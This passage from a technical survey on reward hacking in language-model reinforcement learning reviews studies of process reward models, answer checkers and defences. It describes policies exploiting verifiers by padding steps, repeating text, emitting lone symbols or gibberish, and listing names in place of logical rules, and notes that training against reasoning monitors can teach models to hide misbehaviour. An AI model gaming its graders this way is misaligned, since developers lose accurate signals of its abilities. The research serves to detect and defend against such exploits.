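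Checks also need to be frequent. In the PURE run that collapsed from repetition, accuracy fell abruptly within about five updates after the checker first accepted repetitive solutions. A test every 25 updates could have come too late to prevent the damage, although the run could still have been restarted from a saved checkpoint.

If a task has no answer key, a stronger second verifier can stand in for one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 updates, three stronger models checked the same criteria. On medical questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly "met" criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training verifier, this share stayed between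 15% and 21%.

GPT-4o-mini's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training sooner. The panel's score peaked earlier. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal that needs no second verifier. They show the policy the criteria, let it write answers, and measure how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the criteria:

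gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, criteria)]

The gap is averaged per token, and a value closer to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the criteria. In the four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The researchers ran each setup only once, so it is unclear how reliably the measure would show when to stop training.

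A second verifier can share the first one's mistakes, and it cannot correct for incomplete criteria. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger verifier, judges using the criteria preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A developer should therefore have some outputs judged without the training criteria.

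Simple statistics can reveal some exploits before accuracy does. A growing number of steps may indicate splitting or padding, while a fall to one step suggests merging. Very short outputs and missing answers point to empty text, and repeated phrases to another kind of padding. The share of updates in which every output gets the same reward shows saturation. These measures need to match what the verifier rewards, as the number of cited features did in the access-rule experiment.

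The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that checks on length and format catch only known faults, and that a measure used as a penalty becomes another target for optimization, as the repetition score did in PURE. Statistics kept out of the reward are harder for the policy to learn to evade.

A full training run needs monitoring even if the pilot run showed no problems. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 coding runs and recorded when at least half of a policy's outputs exploited a loophole. The timing varied between runs with identical settings, and policies that used the loophole more often at the start did not always reach that level sooner. Adding a detector to the reward is also risky, because training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide misbehaviour.

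## Building verifiers that are harder to fool

Monitoring can reveal that a policy is exploiting its verifier, but the weakness remains until someone improves the verifier. Researchers have tried making verifiers reason before they judge, retraining them alongside the policy, training them on harder mistakes, having them report uncertainty, and removing biases from verifiers after training. They have tested most of these defences on fixed solutions or in search, and only a few in reinforcement learning.

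A training run has to show that accuracy rises along with the verifier's score, which *Reward Under Attack* calls optimization alignment. Good results in search do not guarantee it. When Gadetsky and colleagues used their two PRMs, one trained on human labels and one trained without labels, to choose among eight solutions, average accuracy over three benchmarks was almost the same, at 60.0% and 60.1%. Yet in the training runs described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B quickly hacked the PRM trained on human labels and never hacked the one trained without them. Training on the label-free PRM's scores alone brought the policy to an average of 54.3% on the same benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for training on final-answer checks.

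Gadetsky and colleagues trained the second PRM by showing a language model several solutions together and having it rate guesses about where the first error lay in each. The PRM learned to make the guesses that the language model rated most plausible. The researchers have not established why this PRM was more robust, and another policy, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked it too.

### Verifiers that reason before judging

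A PRM that outputs a number straight away may be relying on how a step looks, while a generative verifier can redo the calculation first. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built one called ThinkPRM in three stages:

1. Prompt QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K step by step and write out its reasoning.
2. Keep a check only if it is short enough and its verdict on every step matches the human label.
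3. Collect 1,000 such checks, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps, and fine-tune the verifier on them.

Without the fine-tuning, models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Requiring the checks to match every step label also helped. When the researchers required only that the final verdict agree with the correctness of the answer, they collected nearly twice as many checks (128,000 against 65,000), but the resulting verifier performed clearly worse in beam search.

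ThinkPRM beat conventional PRMs by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench's fixed set of solutions, even though the conventional PRMs were trained on about 90 times as many labels. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, its 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 5 points higher than a conventional PRM built on the same model. Averaging four checks of each partial solution added more than 5 points.

The best-of-N experiment on 86 graduate-level physics questions comes closer to testing exploitation. The conventional PRM's accuracy dropped sharply at 32 samples, and ThinkPRM finished 8 points ahead, a difference of only about seven questions. The researchers also pooled the scores of solutions with the same answer, which already limits the influence of a single overrated solution.

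Khalifa and colleagues did not train a policy against ThinkPRM. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose verifier led to better policies when it wrote out its reasons. But their policy still exploited that verifier by appending problems it had already solved.

ThinkPRM also has weaknesses. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, as GenPRM's do. Once it marks a step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. Checking one solution takes roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a training run that samples 16 solutions per problem would need 16,000 to 80,000 tokens to check each set of 16.

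### Verifiers that keep learning

A verifier that is accurate at the start of training may be inaccurate on what the policy writes later. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury dealt with this by training a new PRM on each updated agent's attempts. Two other methods from 2025 update the verifier throughout training.

In *RL Tango*, the policy and a generative verifier take turns learning:

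1. The policy writes several solutions, and a program compares their answers with the known one.
2. The verifier judges each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution.
3. The policy learns from both the answer checks and the step judgements.
4. After every three policy updates, the verifier gets one update, which rewards verdicts that match the answer check.

The verifier never sees step labels, but it is meant to learn to check steps because correct verdicts require it. Early in training, however, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, rejecting them all earns the reward 90% of the time. The researchers fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's size. In this example, each right solution would count three times as much as each wrong one.

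After training, the verifier averaged an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, higher than the other PRMs in the paper's comparison but well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues reached with human labels.

A small reinforcement learning experiment tested the effect of updating the verifier, using the task of joining the last letters of the words in a list, where a program could check every step. Training the verifier along with the policy gave the most accurate policy. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and finished below a policy trained on final answers alone. The paper attributes this to the verifier's inaccurate judgements early on, not to reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows that a bad verifier slows learning, but not that joint training prevents the policy from exploiting the verifier.

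The main GRPO runs put little optimization pressure on the verifier either, because the step judgements had a small and shrinking weight. The paper also argues that sampling the judgements as text makes them harder to hack. Randomness alone cannot make them harder to hack, since a false step that the verifier accepts 80% of the time still earns a positive reward on average.

The other method, PRIME, gets step-level rewards from a model trained only on final answers. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start with two copies of the policy, a reward model that keeps learning and a reference model that stays fixed. Each token of a solution earns

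β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

where β is a constant. If the reward model considers a token twice as probable as the reference model does, the token earns 0.69β. If it considers the token half as probable, the token loses 0.69β. The sum over all tokens is the score for the whole solution, and training pushes that score up for solutions with right answers and down for the rest.

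In every round, the policy writes new solutions, a program checks their answers, and the reward model learns from the results before the policy does. This needs no step labels or extra continuations. Cui and colleagues estimate that the continuations would take about ten times as much sampling. Compared with training on final answers alone, PRIME improved results on hard mathematics problems by 6.9% and learned 2.5 times as efficiently from its samples. Cui and colleagues credit the continual updates for PRIME's success and say they fundamentally mitigate reward hacking. But the policy was also rewarded for right answers, so the gains do not show how well the learned reward would hold up by itself.

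Both methods depend on known answers, and they keep the answer check while adding credit for individual steps. If the labels came from the models themselves, the policy and the verifier could reinforce each other's mistakes. Rahman and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they rewarded agreement with the majority answer and the policy settled on identical wrong answers.

Known answers limit this drift but don't rule it out. If a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, the policy earns a reward for it and the verifier learns to accept it. The expert labels in ProcessBench suggest that such solutions are rare on easy problems but common on olympiad-level ones. In the letter-joining task, the verifier's step judgements improved during training, but each step is trivial to check.

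### Training on mistakes that fool the verifier

Ordinary training data contains few wrong steps that look convincing, so adversarial training adds them. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a generator and a PRM together, so that the generator's wrong steps become harder to detect as the PRM improves. PRISM, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, builds hard wrong examples by looking ahead in existing solutions, without new human labels. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that developers should judge a PRM by the policies trained with it.

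Shihab and Afrin adversarially fine-tuned Qwen's PRM for 60 updates to score edited, wrong solutions at least 0.10 below the correct originals. They added a second loss term to keep its scores on ordinary solutions stable. When they searched again on unseen problems, they still found exploits, but fewer and weaker ones. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing, so the improvement came from the adversarial examples.

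The fine-tuned PRM also became more likely to rank a right solution above a wrong one, with the probability rising from 0.884 to between 0.915 and 0.935. But its scores became less accurate as probabilities.

All the exploits used for this training were padding, so the experiment does not show whether the PRM would resist other kinds of edits. A test with new wording provided little evidence, because those edits had rarely fooled even the original PRM. The researchers also did not train a policy against the improved PRM, and a policy could learn to exploit errors outside the training examples.

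### Verifiers that express doubt

A verifier can give two steps the same score even though one score is based on good evidence and the other is little more than a guess. Some of this uncertainty comes from the labels. If a step leads to the right answer half the time, the success rate measured over 16 continuations will typically be off by about 12 percentage points. A standard PRM is still trained to match that rate as if it were exact.

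Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM to predict a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible chance of success is. Its mean, μ, serves as the usual step score. Its concentration, κ, is high when the curve is narrow. Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes, so a narrow curve in the wrong place costs more than a wide one. The PRM's doubt about a step is the standard deviation of the curve:

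σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

For a score of 0.8, σ is 0.04 if κ is 99 and 0.20 if κ is 3. To choose among solutions, the researchers average the step scores and subtract a penalty for the share of steps with high σ. The table shows how many points best-of-16 added to the accuracy of a single attempt, averaged over four benchmarks of problems with images:

| Model used to build the PRM | Standard PRM | BetaPRM |
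|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +7.75 | +9.04 |
| InternVL3-8B | +7.00 | +8.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +4.58 | +7.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +6.45 | +9.11 |

The two kinds of PRM detected errors about equally well on a static test, so an evaluation on fixed solutions would not have shown the benefit.

Li and colleagues also use BetaPRM to decide when to stop sampling. They generate solutions in batches and stop once the leading solution's score, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds every rival's score plus its own margin. If no solution is clearly ahead, they resample part of a rival, restarting before a weak or uncertain step. This method beat ordinary best-of-16 in all eight comparisons and generated 17% to 34% fewer tokens. Without the stopping rule, it never beat ordinary best-of-16. They suggest that additional candidates may lead an imperfect verifier to choose a wrong one, which fits the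 earlier finding that best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows.

The penalty for doubt offers little protection when the PRM is confidently wrong. By the formula, a step scored 0.98 has a σ of at most 0.14, however low κ is. Optimization favours such high-scoring steps, and the PRM may also assign them a high κ.

Scores can also be too high because a stronger model produced the training labels. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a score into two parts:

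score − policy's chance = (score − labelling model's chance) + (labelling model's chance − policy's chance)

If the labelling model would succeed from a step 80% of the time and the policy only 50%, even a PRM that has learned its labels perfectly overrates the step by 0.3.

BayesianPRM attaches several separate scoring heads to one model. A small network weights the heads by their predicted reliability on the given solution. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−score/β₂), which gives lower-scoring heads more influence. Suppose two equally weighted heads score a step 0.9 and 0.5. With β₂ = 0.4, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the combined score is 0.61 instead of the average, 0.70. If both heads score the step 0.9, the combined score is also 0.9.

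On four benchmarks of problems with images, best-of-16 gave these average accuracies:

| Selection method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.3 |
| Standard PRM | 55.0 |
| BetaPRM | 55.7 |
| BayesianPRM | 56.5 |

Leaving out the shift towards lower scores lowered results by about 0.8 points. These gains are small, since results on single benchmarks typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points between training runs. In the same tests, BetaPRM chose better solutions than the standard PRM but was worse at predicting the chance of success, so its uncertainty estimates may not be well calibrated. Qiao and colleagues tested best-of-N only at 16 samples, so it is unclear whether pessimism prevents a decline at larger N. Neither their paper nor the BetaPRM paper includes a reinforcement learning test.

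Ensembles were already a common defence for reward models that score whole responses. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported that ensembles help mitigate overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can expose a mistake only if its members disagree about it, and step-level verifiers often share mistakes, as they appeared to in Choudhury's agent experiment.

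Shihab and Afrin found similar overlap between two PRMs from different developers. Every edit that fooled Qwen's PRM also fooled one from the RLHFlow project, and 93% of the edits that fooled the RLHFlow PRM fooled Qwen's. But the largest score increase in a search aimed at the RLHFlow PRM was 0.005, compared with 0.294 for Qwen's. Combining the two PRMs could therefore weaken an exploit without removing it. BayesianPRM's heads have the same underlying model and training set, so they may share more blind spots than separately developed PRMs do.

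### Correcting a finished verifier

Some methods leave the verifier's weights alone and adjust its scores. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, a paper presented at AAAI, start from the idea that some features of a text, such as stock phrases or step length, raise a PRM's score without making the reasoning correct. They look for these features inside the PRM and average out their influence:

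1. Train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activity while it reads about 190,000 solution steps.
2. Label the steps from beam search that are wrong but score highly.
3. Find the features whose average activity differs most between these steps and all others.
4. Score each new step several times, setting the selected features to a different level each time.
5. Average the results, weighting each level by how common it is in the data.

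Suppose a wrong step scores 0.95 because such a feature is active, and would score 0.75 without it. A correct step scores 0.85 without the feature and would score 0.93 with it. If the feature is active in 20% of steps, the adjusted scores are

wrong step: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79

correct step: 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.87

The correct step now ranks first.

The researchers tested the adjustment in beam search with three policies and two PRMs. It improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of policy, PRM and dataset, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. Averaged over the three policies, the results were:

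| PRM | MATH, before → after (%) | GSM8K, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 55.1 → 58.6 | 76.7 → 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 59.5 → 61.9 | 79.2 → 80.5 |

The adjustment lowered the scores of wrong, high-scoring steps by only about 0.04 on average and left the scores of other steps almost unchanged. Changing randomly chosen features had hardly any effect on either group. In one of the paper's examples, the PRM gives 0.973 to a step that requires x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. An average reduction would still leave it at about 0.93. The method can therefore change which step is chosen when scores are close, but it does not make the PRM detect the error.

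The selected features may also be relevant to correctness. The comparison group contains both correct steps and wrong steps with low scores, so a feature could stand out because it marks a type of problem on which the PRM is often wrong. Averaging out such a feature could discard useful information along with the bias.

Song and colleagues used a beam width of 4 throughout and did not train a policy against the adjusted scores. Their list of features comes from mistakes that earlier searches found. A policy in training could learn to exploit other features, and the developer would then have to label new failures and repeat the analysis.

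## Checking the final answer instead of the steps, or as well

As long as the reward comes from a learned model, a policy can find new weaknesses in it. For problems with known answers, developers can leave the learned model out and reward only the final answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it usually works like this:

1. The policy writes several solutions to a problem and puts each final answer in a fixed place, such as a box.
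2. A program compares the answer with the known one. If the solution is code, the program runs it on test cases.
3. A solution earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. GRPO or a similar algorithm compares the rewards within the group and gives every token of a solution the same advantage.

In the problem about Mira's change, Solution A gets a reward of 1 and Solution B gets 0. Copying Solution B's two opening lines into Solution A leaves its reward at 1. The reward doesn't depend on the steps, so padding a solution, or splitting or merging its steps, doesn't change it. This also means that padding isn't penalized unless the solution hits the length limit.

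GRPO gives a correct solution more weight when correct solutions are rare in its group. If one of 16 solutions is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong solution's is −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-known use of this method. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. During 10,400 training updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although neither reward depended on length. Neither reward measured readability either, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese.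 For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

The report gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since labels from models may be poor and people cannot label enough steps. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

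DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position can, so the company capped how far the search could extend each partial solution. With this cap, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model that guided the search was also hard to train, so the policy and the value model did not keep improving each other.

*DeepSeek-R1* says that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but that in large-scale training their benefit was small compared with the extra computation. It gives no accuracy figures for these attempts, and it warns that the failures don't show that the methods cannot work.

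The company still used learned reward models to judge helpfulness on general tasks, where no program can check the answer. It added them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### No signal when every sample passes or fails

The policy learns nothing from a problem if all the solutions in a group get the same reward. When the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of G solutions is

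p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the problem | No signal with 8 solutions | No signal with 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Sampling more solutions helps, but the hardest problems need hundreds or thousands of samples. In Agrawal, Liu and Huang's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of a harder training set. After one pass of ordinary GRPO training, these shares were still 39.3% and 77.5%.

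Groups in which every solution passes matter less, because the policy can already solve the problem. But an answer check doesn't improve the reasoning on these groups, as when the outcome-only verifier saturated in the access-rule experiment.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution to Mira's problem might claim that 4 × 3 = 14 and then that 20 − 14 = 8. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is correct, the solution gets a reward of 1, and training makes both false steps more likely. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that rewards for such solutions were one reason researchers first proposed process supervision. The ProcessBench labels suggest that the risk is greatest on olympiad-level problems, where models have the most to learn.

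A related failure occurs when the checker tests only part of what the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some answers hid the list inside a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

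To catch these shortcuts, the researchers renamed every train and car, kept their colours and other properties, and tested the same answer again. The renaming breaks an answer that only lists names, but doesn't affect a real rule.

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule (%) | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 368 |
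| OLMo-3.1, 32B | 2 | 13 |
| OLMo-3, 32B | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo-3, 7B | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |

Most shortcuts appeared on the harder tasks, where a real rule was difficult to find. The paper's summary attributes the shortcuts to training on verifiable rewards, since models without that training produced none. But two OLMo-3 models that had the training also produced none, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3, produced some.

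Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 updates, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, the reward began to diverge from the score on renamed tasks at about update 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one kind of task, but it shows that a policy can learn to exploit a checker that applies its own rules without error.

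### Checkers that reject right answers or accept nonsense

Even short answers can be hard to compare, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on model-written solutions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected 14% of right answers on average. They made this error more often on harder datasets and with stronger models, whose answers take more varied forms.

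The researchers therefore built a hybrid checker. A rule-based program checks each answer first, and a language model checks it again only if the program rejects it. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the rules alone averaged 55.0% accuracy on six benchmarks. Adding an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model to the checker raised the average to 57.3% and increased training time by about 26%.

They then fine-tuned the small model on checking answers, which made it more accurate on fixed examples. In training, however, the reward it gave rose sharply after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's reference judgements stopped rising with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. Accuracy eventually collapsed, and even the best checkpoint reached only 55.6%.

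The table compares three of the models that gave second judgements. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers accepted, both measured on answers that the rules had rejected.

| Checking model | Precision | Recall | Empty symbols accepted (%) | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6 | No |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5 | Yes |
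| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2 | No |

Neither accuracy on fixed examples nor the attack test fully predicted whether the policy would exploit a verifier. The untuned verifier accepted empty symbols almost as often as the fine-tuned one and accepted gibberish about twice as often (20.8% against 10.6%), yet the policy never exploited it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to discover these weaknesses. If so, a stronger policy might exploit them.

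xVerify gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers recommend this kind of checker because there is less text for an answer to steer. That seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that written reasons made a step-level verifier a better source of reward. But comparing an answer with a reference takes less reasoning than judging a solution without one. xVerify also had different training data, so its design may not be what made it robust.

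### When errors follow a pattern

*Wrong the Same Way* describes two conflicting accounts of how wrongly accepted answers affect training. In one, training on verifiable rewards works despite them, and any exploit comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies exploits. The kind of error explains part of the conflict. If a checker wrongly rejects 20% of right answers and wrongly accepts 20% of wrong ones at random, a right answer still earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction.

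Egashira and colleagues studied checker errors that depend on what the policy writes. In their arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections mostly delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and an OLMo policy added repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then kept learning arithmetic.

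Wrong acceptances did more damage. A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was accepting nearly everything by about update 50, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer, made the checker stricter but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy's answers to one side.

To explain why the trigger word "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to collapse, they measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would give to solutions containing the trigger. Suppose two of four solutions are right, so a perfect checker gives them +1 and the others −1. A word that appears only in the right solutions has a conditional advantage of +1, and a word that appears only in the wrong ones has −1. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if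 this value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear.

Using a perfect checker for every tenth update largely eliminated the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required a perfect checker for every second update. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once the faulty checker accepted every solution, its updates provided no learning signal, so the policy learned only from the perfect checks.

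A developer cannot find the wrong answers that a checker accepts by studying the rewards, because they get the same reward of 1 as right answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even the complete training record does not help detect them. It proposes auditing some of the responses and using the resulting labels to correct the training updates. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in contextual bandits, which are simple problems with one choice at a time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) suggests testing the checker on many generated inputs before training begins. This can expose bugs such as a checker running only the tests that the policy can see.

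### Adding step scores to answer checks

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses

reward = λ × share of correct steps + (1 − λ) × answer check

with λ set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. At 0.9, a wrong solution with eight of ten steps correct earns 0.72, while a right solution whose steps don't match the reference solution earns only 0.10. A wrong solution can earn at most λ and a right one at least 1 − λ, so any λ below 0.5 keeps right solutions ahead. But if every solution in a group is wrong, only the step scores differ, and GRPO magnifies those differences however small λ is.

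PURE adds the step and final-answer advantages together instead of adding the rewards. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and gave each step an advantage based on its min-form return. If the problem had a known answer, they then added the solution's answer reward minus the average answer reward of the other seven. With two right solutions out of eight, this adds 0.86 to the advantage of every token in a right solution and subtracts 0.29 for every token in a wrong one. In the combined runs, only about 800 of the 8,000 training problems had known answers. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

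| Policy | Before training (%) | Answers alone (%) | Step scores alone (%) | Step scores and a tenth of the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Combining step scores with a final-answer reward gave the best results for all three policies. The largest lead, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is also the least certain because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model scored 82.5% on that set with the combination and 60.0% with either reward alone. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is only about 0.6 points. The combined runs also used twice the learning rate of the runs with step scores alone.

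Checking a tenth of the answers was enough to prevent empty responses in these runs, but a perfect check at every tenth update did not stop collapse in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. Checking this sparsely was also not enough in PURE's own runs with summed returns. A few true rewards can correct a policy only if the remaining rewards don't push it too hard in the wrong direction.

### Using step scores only when every answer fails

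VeriGate, which Agrawal, Liu and Huang presented in May 2026, keeps the answer check in charge and uses the PRM only to fill its silences:

1. The policy writes eight solutions, and a program checks their answers.
2. If some are right and some wrong, training uses the answers alone.
3. If all are right, the PRM stays off.
4. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step, and the method computes each step's summed return.
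5. The method subtracts the average of all the returns in the group, divides by their standard deviation, and gives the result to every token in the step.

The paper proves that these advantages don't change if the policy raises every return in the group by the same amount. It presents this as protection against reward hacking, but the guarantee is narrow. For example, it doesn't cover a policy that raises every step's score by 0.1, because the first return then rises by 0.2 in a two-step solution and by 0.4 in a four-step one.

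Padding a solution with extra steps can still be rewarded for the same reason. Suppose a group contains two failed solutions, one with two steps and one with four, and every step scores 0.5. The first step of the short solution gets an advantage of −0.16, and the first step of the long one gets +1.72. The protection comes mainly from the gate, which ignores the step scores if at least one solution in the group is right.

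The table averages the paper's results on six benchmarks:

| Reward | 1.5B policy (%) | 7B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone, GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Answers alone, improved GRPO (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 | Not tested |
| Product of step scores alone | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7 | Not tested |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | Not tested |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

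The paper reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, VeriGate gained 3.0 over ordinary GRPO with the smaller policy and 1.6 with the larger one. About two of the smaller policy's three points come from one benchmark, AMC.

Most of the benefit over direct PRM optimization comes from the gate. Adding it to the product of step scores raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's finer credit for steps added another 1.1 points. Direct optimization hardly hurt the larger policy, but that run updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could drift.

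Agrawal, Liu and Huang also trained the smaller policy only on problems that it still failed in every attempt after a first pass of GRPO. With direct optimization, the solutions scored 0.51 on the PRM used in training and 0.03 on the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, a clear sign of exploitation. With VeriGate, they scored 0.20 and 0.14. Agrawal, Liu and Huang interpret the VeriGate scores as a sign of better reasoning, but fewer than 2% of the answers were right with either method, so this interpretation rests on the *Math-Shepherd* score.

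### Why the studies disagree

The table shows how much each use of step scores changed accuracy compared with training on answers alone. The benchmarks differ, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Study | Policy size | Use of step scores | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Xu and colleagues | 1.5B and 7B | Bounded and added to answer checks | −0.4 to +0.9 |
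| Cheng and colleagues | 7B | Alone, min-form | +1.0 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 7B | Alone, PRM trained without labels | +1.7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 7B | Alone, 14B generative verifier | +3.5 |
| Agrawal, Liu and Huang | 1.5B | Alone, product | −14.7 |
| Agrawal, Liu and Huang | 1.5B | Only when every answer fails | +3.0 |

The credit rule explains the worst result, because the same PRM helped once the gate restricted it. Verifier quality probably explains some of the rest. Rahman and colleagues used a verifier that wrote out its reasoning and was twice the size of the policy, while Gao, Xu and colleagues trained theirs on noisy hard labels.

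The quality of the answer checker matters too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gained 2.3 points just by accepting more correct answers, about as much as most of the gains in the table. Where step scores beat a rule-based checker, part of the lead may therefore come from the rules rejecting correct answers. Finding out would require repeating the comparisons with a better answer checker.

Small policies may gain more from step scores because they rarely reach right answers to hard problems. *FaithMed* (2026), which trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on medical reasoning, got larger gains from adding step-level rewards than from outcome rewards alone. A single process reward for the whole attempt worked less reliably. In DeepSeek's early experiments, answer checks improved AIME results little for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but substantially for models with 32 billion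 or more. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Gao, Xu and colleagues saw almost no benefit from step scores in policies as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

The right comparison for a step-level verifier depends on how many problems have known answers. If all of them do, step scores are useful only if they improve on an answer-based reward that already works, and they have the most room to do so on problems where every attempt fails. If only some do, a combination like PURE's lets the policy train on the rest as well. If none do, the main comparison is with other imperfect judges rather than with an answer checker.

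The length of training may matter most for large models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and PURE both used 512 solutions per update, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates and PURE for at most 1,000. PURE's policies learned faster from step scores than from answer checks, an advantage that matters more in a short run. In a long run, training on answer checks has time to catch up, and the policy has more time to find the PRM's errors.

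## Formal verification of steps and whole proofs

A PRM can misjudge a step, and an answer check ignores the steps altogether. A proof checker avoids both problems, but only if someone writes the problem and its solution in a formal language. In Lean, the language of most recent work, the problem about Mira's change looks like this:

```lean
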